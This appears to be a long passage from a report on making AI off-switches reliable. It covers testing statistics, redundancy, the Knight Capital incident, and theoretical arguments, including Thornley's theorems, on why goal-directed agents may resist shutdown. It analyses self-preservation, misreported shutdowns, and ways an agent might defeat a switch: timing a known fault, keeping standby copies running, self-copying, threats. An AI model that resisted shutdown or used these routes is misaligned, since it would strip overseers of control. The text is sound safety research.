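Covering combinations of four factors is only useful if real faults rarely involve more than four. NIST began investigating this in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, while combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 93% and combinations of up to three for 98%. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions. Failures in the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server took at most six conditions, and NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that needed seven.

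This finding is the best reason to think that testing can work despite the number of possible states. If every fault in a program involves six factors or fewer, testing all combinations of six will expose every fault, and most of the billions of other states can go untested. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that nobody can guarantee finding every defect.

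The evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls included enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure, and a failure with ten contributing causes is presumably harder to explain than one with two. However, NIST cites several studies in which tests of combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. This is stronger evidence than the recalls, because exhaustive tests would also have caught faults that involved more factors.

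The method works best when each setting has few values. For combinations of t settings out of n, each with v values, the number of tests grows roughly as v^t × log n, so it rises slowly as settings are added but quickly as each setting gains values. With 20 settings of ten values each, covering all combinations of four may take about 20,000 tests. For a quantity such as time, testers pick a few representative values and assume that the program treats the values in between the same way.

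The order of events can also matter. Revoking an agent's login before ending its session may leave different things unfinished than revoking it afterwards. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 orders. In the NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues, only 14 tests cover every order of any three of the ten events, and 72 cover every order of any four.

A covering array can include only the factors that somebody thought of. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) studied what programmers call Mandelbugs, faults with causes so complex that they seem to occur at random. These tend to involve more factors than ordinary bugs, including indirect ones such as the timing of events or what else the computer is running. Combinatorial tests can find them, but only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

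Nobody can list every factor that might affect an AI agent's behavior. The agent takes in text, in which any word might matter, and a trained model contains no line of code such as "if the pressure is below 10" for a tester to target. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, is based on the view that conventional coverage measures and formal verification cannot be applied to systems such as self-driving cars. Its researchers are developing ways to measure how much of the real range of weather, lighting, road markings and pedestrians a set of tests covers.

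Some of the idea carries over to AI. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested image and text classifiers on blurred, rescaled or otherwise altered inputs. Three kinds of alteration with six levels each (including zero) give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three. If the alterations acted independently, a classifier that was right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each alteration alone would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Alterations often interact, so the researchers trained a second model on the results for one and two alterations and used it to predict the rest. The second model's error was under 7% for combinations of three and four alterations.

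That is useful for estimating average accuracy, but it would not help much to detect an off-switch that fails once in 10,000 attempts, because the estimate's error is hundreds of times larger than that failure rate.

These difficulties affect tests of the agent more than tests of its off-switch. A program that ends sessions and revokes credentials can be ordinary software with settings engineers can list, so combinatorial testing suits it well. The NIST results apply less as a stop depends more on how the model responds.

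### Halting every copy, or halting one copy in several ways

Redundancy makes a shutdown harder when there are extra copies of the AI system, and easier when there are extra ways to stop one copy.

Suppose an agent runs at k sites and people have to halt it at all of them. If the halt works at each site with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it works at all of them with probability 0.99^k. That is 0.90 for ten sites and 0.37 for a hundred. For the halt to work at all hundred sites with probability 0.99, it could fail at each site only about once in 10,000 attempts.

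The calculation matters most when one surviving copy can continue the harm, such as a standby that takes over the work of the copies that stopped. If a hundred copies each do a little damage, halting 99 of them ends most of it. Assuming that the sites fail independently is also pessimistic. If they all share one stop program and fail only when it fails, all hundred halt 99 times in 100 and keep running the other time.

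Now suppose there is one copy and two ways to stop it, such as a command that ends the program and a breaker that cuts its power. If each fails 1% of the time and they fail independently, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent, as poor maintenance did to both breakers at the Salem nuclear plant. Suppose the stop command and the remote breaker each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a login system that staff need for both. Both channels then fail together 0.1% of the time from the shared cause and another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of the time by coincidence. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 0.1% would remain.

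Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a shared AI model can also be a common cause of failure. A monitor built on the model it monitors could therefore make the same mistakes.

Having different people build each channel helps less than one might expect, because separate teams can make the same mistake about the same hard part of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that the versions failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson could reject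 with 99% confidence.

Testers also can't easily show that two channels are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

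The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby partly solve this problem by pairing a complex channel with one so simple that its design may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 100 demands, and engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that the simple channel's design is perfect, design faults should defeat both channels at most once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying these two numbers is safer than multiplying two failure rates, because a perfect design handles hard situations as well as easy ones. A plain relay that cuts the power is a good candidate for the simple channel, though engineers would still have to test it for wear and keep the agent and its software away from the wiring.

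### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose staff press an off-switch 300 times and it works every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so staff can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

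These numbers are manageable for a simple software switch. If each trial takes ten seconds, 3,000 clean trials take a little over eight hours and bound the failure rate at 0.1%, the worst rate the process industry allows at safety integrity level 3. In a system with a hundred sites, each site's failure rate has to be about 0.01% for all of them to halt 99% of the time, so staff would have to run 30,000 clean trials at each site that had its own stop program.

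Flight control is much harder to test. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If engineers tested one copy continuously, they would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

However, the testing time needed depends on how often the program has to act. Flight software may handle ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control. But an off-switch that people use a few times a year is much closer to these systems than to flight software.

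Testers usually find a fault, repair it and continue testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this process for a military command system. The estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs to 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved nearly fourfold, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

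Repairs can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce any amount of unreliability, so it is cautious to restart the count of clean trials after every repair. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) gives the example of an AI system that controls a power station. Testers find that it mistakenly shuts the station down when demand is high, so engineers add a rule against shutdowns above a certain level of demand. The rule then blocks an emergency shutdown that the station needs.

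In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper from two decades earlier. They stood by its message but said that cheap computing had moved the limits. Engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of trials, and more of the doubt is about whether the simulator resembles reality and whether the program that marks each trial as a success or failure is right. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They argued that the limit depends on the evidence and the system, since a protection program of a few lines differs greatly from an air traffic control network.

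The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, each trial is independent of the others, the failure rate stays the same, and the tester recognises a failure. All four conditions can fail for an AI agent. Its developer may update the model between the test and the emergency. An agent that keeps notes can carry information from one trial into the next, and some models recognise when they are in a test. If the agent reports on its own shutdown, a false report would count as a success.

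The rule applies only when dangerous conditions arise by chance, and an agent working against the switch could create them on purpose. Suppose a stop command fails only while the agent is copying a certain file, which happens once in a million ordinary moments. Thirty thousand random trials would almost certainly miss the fault, which would hardly matter for an ordinary program. But an agent that discovered the fault could start copying the file whenever it expected a shutdown, and the switch would then fail nearly every time. Human attackers pose the same problem in computer security, and more random trials do little to solve it. Testers have to search deliberately for the worst case, or remove the agent's influence over the conditions in which the switch operates.

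### Knight Capital, August 2012

A program that doesn't adapt to anything can also do great damage before anyone stops it. Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty orders from one of its programs lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

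The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

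In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. To activate it, the programmers reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, old code they meant to delete. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders properly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million transactions, buying and selling 397 million shares.

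Knight had received warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

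The technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, perhaps because the newest change seemed the most likely cause. Those servers still had the Power Peg code, and without the new code the same flag started Power Peg there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

A simpler remedy was to disconnect the router from the market. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But the SEC found that the firm lacked clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute that the router kept trading. Disconnecting it would not have undone the earlier trades. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not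 meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, and it lost the money on those positions.

The fault fits Kuhn's pattern because it took only three conditions: the reused flag, the leftover code and the missing counter. A test of all three together would have exposed it, but a tester would have had to list "old code remains on one server" as a factor, and Knight's staff believed they were removing that code. Missing a server also becomes more likely as the number of servers grows. If a technician updates each server correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right only 92% of the time.

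The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a disaster recovery test after real trading had resumed. Knight fixed that problem but did not look broadly at what else could send mistaken orders.

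### Predicting a program and stopping it

Mathematicians have proved that no computer method can examine a program in advance and determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. Examining an AI system's program this way is therefore not a general substitute for testing.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

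In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever output a certain word.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). For any program T and any input, one can build a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so a checker that could recognise every harmful program would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. They conclude that nobody can build a perfect containment procedure, one that lets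 a program run only if it will not harm people.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, and engineers only have to deal with the programs they actually run. They can prove useful things about many of those, especially simple ones. They can also use a cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe, although it will reject some harmless ones too. Dalrymple directs a £59 million British programme that aims for proofs of this kind. AI would help to produce narrow applications for places such as power grids, each with a mathematical proof that the application stays within set limits. A separate program would check the proof. The proof would hold only while the real grid matched the mathematical model of it, so operators would have to keep monitoring for differences.

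A real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, so Turing's halting problem is solvable for it in principle. This hardly helps in practice, because one gigabyte of memory has 2^(8 billion) possible states.

A stronger reply is that stopping a program doesn't require predicting it. When someone cuts the power to a server, every program on it ends, including those that would have run for ever and those whose behaviour no checker could work out. A timer can also end each program after an hour, whatever the program would have done next. Neither Rice's theorem nor the result by Alfonseca and colleagues is relevant to whether such a device works.

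Prediction matters again when someone has to decide when to press the switch. A person who waits for proof that a program will do harm may act only after the harm is done. Fixed limits partly avoid this problem. People can cap the purchasing agent's weekly spending without predicting what it will do, and a similar cap on Knight's router would have stopped it early in the morning. But a limit works only for quantities that people can measure, and it may halt a system that was doing nothing wrong.

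### Normal accidents and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that combine two features will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is complex interactions, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators can't readily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little room to improvise. Perrow expected small faults in such systems to combine now and then into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

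His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The emergency shutdown worked within seconds, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a control-room light went off, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

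Perrow distrusted extra safety devices because each one adds interactions and may encourage people to run a system harder. He also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge, since complex interactions require people on the spot to be free to investigate and adapt, while tight coupling requires everyone to carry out a response planned in advance. Knight's engineers faced this dilemma in 2012, when they needed time to investigate the router but could get it only by disconnecting first.

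Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that operate dangerous and complex technology with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. They credited this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem take charge. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing.

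Scott Sagan tested both accounts against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. In some of them, safety devices had created new dangers.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, raised the more basic objection that Perrow's theory is hard to test because it gives no way to measure complexity or coupling. He added that few accidents fit its definition, and Perrow himself accepted that most accidents have simpler causes. Hopkins doubted that even Three Mile Island qualified. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had warned about the problem in memos, but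 no action followed in time.

Hopkins's objection applies well to Knight Capital. A check by a second person could have prevented the failure, and the firm had already had a warning in 2011, so the case is poor evidence that accidents are inevitable. It still looks like a normal accident, in that old code, a reused flag and a missed server combined faster than staff could understand them. The case better supports Perrow's view of coupling, because once trading had started the staff had no time to work out what was wrong.

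People can sometimes loosen the coupling. If the purchasing agent's orders wait an hour before they go to suppliers, a manager who stops the agent can also cancel everything it ordered in the past hour. The delay slows the factory a little. Knight could not have delayed its orders this way, because share prices move within seconds and its customers were paying for quick execution.

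## Why a goal-directed system may interfere with its off-switch

Unlike Knight Capital's faulty router, an AI agent that plans ahead might act to keep itself running. If it has a task to finish and can work out that a shutdown would prevent this, blocking the shutdown becomes a step in the task. Researchers call behaviour that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown "shutdown resistance". The argument that goal-directed systems will tend towards it doesn't assume that they fear death or dislike people.

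### The argument, premise by premise

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a drive towards self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a chess robot that gets points only for winning games. An unplugged robot wins nothing, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected score will try to stop people from unplugging it. Stuart Russell made the same argument about a coffee-fetching robot in *Human Compatible* (2019) and extended it to "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), considers the qualification "more or less" important because some objectives are exceptions.

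The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve some goal.
2. If someone switches it off, it will achieve less of that goal.
3. It can foresee this, and it can do something that makes a shutdown less likely.
4. Doing so costs less, measured by the goal, than the shutdown would.

A goal-directed system may interfere with its off-switch for an instrumental reason, meaning that staying on is only a means to its goal. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different goals would all find certain means useful, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

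Each premise can fail. For example, if the standby copy of the manufacturer's purchasing agent would take over the ordering, switching off the first copy would hardly affect the factory's supplies. Omohundro thought copies would reduce the incentive for self-protection without removing it, because a system can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of another system's.

### A task worth ten points

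Suppose a system scores 10 points if it finishes a task and zero otherwise. There is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down before it finishes. The system can prevent this with certainty by blocking the switch, but the lost time lowers its score by 1 point.

If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it blocks the switch, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it blocks. In general, blocking pays when it costs less than the chance of shutdown times the value at stake, here 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Small changes to the example can reverse the choice:

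| Change to the example | Expected points if it leaves the switch alone | Expected points if it blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | Block |
| Blocking costs 3 | 8 | 7 | Leave |
| Blocking works only 40% of the time | 8 | 7.8 | Leave |
| 15% chance that people notice the attempt and shut the system down | 8 | 7.5 | Leave |
| The system has already banked 6 of the 10 points | 9.2 | 9 | Leave |
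| The task is worth 100 | 80 | 99 | Block |
| The system does not know that it has a switch | 10 (its own estimate) | 9 | Leave |

The last row describes many existing systems. As Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does not know that people can shut it down and could not stop them. Its goals, if it has any, therefore don't affect whether people can shut it down.

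*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects to Omohundro's example of a chess robot. It argues that a chess program searches only chess positions and that its goal has no meaning outside them. With more computing power, it would search more positions, but none of them would include its power supply. This is a good objection if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is much weaker for an AI agent that reads e-mail and runs commands, since the e-mail may mention a planned shutdown and the commands may affect the server it runs on.

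### Thornley's three theorems

The example assumes a system that adds up expected points. The philosopher Thornley asks how much weaker the assumptions could be. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

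In his framework, a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories based on the agent's own beliefs. The agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither. Describing the agent as having preferences requires only that it act as if it had them.

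The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case people press it with probability g. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. So f < g < h. Write P for what the agent expects if someone presses the button and U for what it expects if nobody does. The theorems use these conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols | Theorem |
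|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options do not change how the agent ranks two lotteries | If X ≽ Y in one option set, X ≽ Y in all | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction now | Prevent gives fP + (1 − f)U | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not mind interfering as such | t ~ t′ if they differ only in Prevent, Leave or Cause | 1 |
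| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing | If X ~ Y, then 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z | 1 |
| Better Chances | A higher chance of the better result is better | For p > q: X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y | 1 |
| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter | t ~ t′ if both are the same | 3 |
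| Patience | The agent will give up something now for enough later | (i − e, j + ke) ≻ (i, j) ≻ (i + e, j − le) | 3 |

In the last row, i and j are utilities at an earlier and a later step, e is the amount the agent gives up or gains early, and k and l set how much it must gain or lose later in exchange.

The First Theorem links an agent's preferences to its actions. Let U be an outcome in which the off-switch stays unpressed, and P one in which it is pressed. An agent that prefers U to P will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers P to U will try to cause it. Suppose the chance of a press is 5% if the agent tries to prevent it, 20% if the agent leaves the switch alone, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. Suppose also that the agent does not mind interfering as such, so U is equally good whichever action led to it, and so is P. The three actions then differ only in their chances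 of U, which are 95%, 80% and 10%. By Better Chances, the principle that an agent prefers the action more likely to lead to its preferred outcome, an agent that prefers U will try to prevent the pressing.

Some agents would prefer to be switched off. One example is a customer-service agent that loses a point for every complaint and earns nothing for good work. It expects to lose points for as long as it runs, so it would score higher if it were switched off. It could behave badly to provoke people into pressing the button. Conitzer considers giving AI systems the goal of being shut down as a failsafe, but warns that such a system might also start other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.

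This theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so if it prefers some option to X, it also prefers that option to Y.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time and find from zero to five facts, and for either length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs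 and must prefer one length over the other in at least 30. An agent that cared less about how many facts it found could be indifferent more often, but it would be worse at finding them.

So far, interfering with the button has cost nothing. **The Third Theorem** adds a price. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not care whether it shuts down at the second step or runs through that step finding nothing. Then:

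(0, 101, shutdown) ≻ (50, 0, shutdown) ~ (50, shutdown)

By Transitivity, the agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid a shutdown at the second.

The general proof compares a run R, in which the agent keeps going, with a run S that is the same until a shutdown cuts it short. By Patience, the agent prefers to R some run A with e less utility early and more later, and it prefers R to some run B with e more early and less later. By Completeness, the agent ranks R at least as high as S or S at least as high as R. In the first case, it also prefers A to S, so it would give up e early to avoid the shutdown. In the second case, it prefers S to B, so it would forgo e early to cause the shutdown.

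Two traits that make an agent useful also make it more likely to interfere with its off-switch. An agent that distinguishes good results from bad more finely will more often have a preference about whether the switch is pressed, and a more patient agent will give up more to act on that preference. A very impatient agent would give up little, but it couldn't carry out long projects.

These results depend on conditions, and a designer who wants a safe agent has to break at least one of them. Thornley finds none that a useful agent could clearly violate while staying shutdownable. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would break the indifference condition, but the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, and could still mislead the person at the button or build a decoy.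 An unusually large reward might also outweigh its dislike. Thornley sees more promise in dropping Completeness, as some of the designs in the next section do.

### Do trained models have goals of this kind?

The theorems apply to an agent whose choices fit a stable ranking, but developers don't write such a ranking into a language model. The model learns from text and feedback, and a user then gives it a task in words. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a system that plays chess or directs air traffic would need desires, since most technology works without them.

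The theorems would not apply to a model that chose differently when the same options were reordered, because it would have no fixed ranking of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility and acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. Some theorists argue that enough training would produce such agents anyway, because an inconsistent agent can be led into a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off, but Tarsney doubts this argument.

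An unstable ranking would not make a model safe to stop, though. Conitzer points out that the prompt is never the only influence on a model's output. A model that had learned in training to complete every objective might postpone a shutdown that its prompt told it to put first, even if this habit were not part of any consistent set of preferences. An agent that obstructed shutdown under only some wordings would also be harder to test than one that always did so.

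The instrumental argument may also need less goal stability than the critics suppose. If the purchasing agent pursues "never let the factory run out of valves" for only one afternoon, and someone tries to stop it that afternoon, all four premises can hold.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim and tests it on OLMo-3, a language model, at several stages of training. It uses six kinds of task based on the classic drives. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, with 0.5 as the cut-off. This test detects instrumental reasoning in what a model writes, which may not match how the model acts.

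### Is staying on useful for most goals?

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and asks what would follow if they were random. He thinks the standard argument too quickly infers that something is worth pursuing because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one would be a poor plan because of the effort and the risk of failure. He is thus challenging the fourth premise, that interfering with the off-switch would set back the system's goals less than being shut down would.

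To model random desires, Gallow assigns each possible world a value at random, with no world favoured in advance. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if only one leads to shutdown.

Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose it is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent usually waits.

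Gallow shows that a bias towards more choices can make an agent less likely to stay on. In the example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Several results that seem to contradict Gallow also depend on counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down and remain off forever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If the four states have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in random order, a patient agent does best by staying on in three quarters of cases, because the off state has the highest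 reward in only a quarter.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. If Dreamland has 30 states, it contains the highest reward 30 times out of 33, so by the same reasoning about nine in ten agents would go there and never leave. If that is right, the danger has an easy remedy. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the 30 states as much the same, then the number of states is little evidence of whether the agent would accept an ordinary shutdown.

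Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a related theorem in 2023 about the goals that agents learn in training. Their model treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely, even if the functions disagree about new situations. For each function that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping rewards between states produces others that favour staying on. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that trained models generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never included albino snakes.

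These objections seriously weaken the claim that a system with unknown goals will probably resist shutdown. They weaken Russell's coffee example much less, in which people chose the goal and know what it is. Developers train systems to finish tasks rather than sampling goals at random, and a system usually needs to be running to finish a task itself. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

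*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies along these lines, deriving the direction of the incentive from premises about what an agent needs to persist, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It concedes that the size of the incentive is an open question. This is a large concession because, in the worked example, staying on was always worth something, and whether the system blocked the switch depended on whether it would gain more by staying on than it would lose by blocking the switch.

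Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that convergence lacks support and do not claim to disprove it. In his model, power is useful for a wide range of goals, but telling which of two options gives an agent more power often requires knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since it could then secure almost any outcome it wanted.

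The critics disagree about some drives. Gallow thinks agents would often preserve their desires, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require this. The disagreement matters when people want to stop a system so they can retrain it.

### Other goals, and the request itself

Thorstad also objects, more generally, that agents have many goals at once. Money would help him with a lot of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Staying on might likewise be useful to an AI system that still gives more weight to doing what people ask. Omohundro's account allows for this, since he describes the drives as tendencies that systems act on unless something counteracts them. His chess robot becomes violent because its goal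 gives weight only to chess.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks.

A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could cause harm. Suppose someone asks the system in the worked example to stop, and it concludes from this that continuing has a 10% chance of causing harm worth −100 points. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and stopping is worth 0, so it stops. If it valued the same harm at −50, continuing would be worth 4 and it would carry on. It would also carry on if it were confident that the person was mistaken.

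This reply therefore works only if the system cares enough about the harm and trusts the person enough. Thorstad thinks that even if developers cannot make systems do exactly what people want, much more is needed to show that a system would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe. Thornley worries that nobody can currently measure how strong or how general a model's concern is.

Thorstad is arguing about existential catastrophe, but it takes much less to make an off-switch unreliable. An AI purchasing agent might care about people and still judge that a shutdown on Friday evening would idle the factory on Monday. It could then keep its standby copy running over the weekend, believing that it was helping.

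### What capability changes

A system's goal can stay the same while its best action changes. Blocking pays when p × q × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of shutdown that the system foresees, q is the share of that risk it can remove, V is the value at stake and c is the cost. Here the task is worth 10 points to all three systems:

| System | p | q | c | Gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
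| Does not know about the switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Knows about the switch but has only clumsy methods | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Has effective, cheap methods | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.3 |

The first two systems leave the switch alone, but the third interferes with it. Someone who had tested only the first two might conclude that systems with this goal are safe to stop. More capable systems also have more ways to interfere. Thornley's examples include copying themselves to new servers, making threats and blocking access to the power source.

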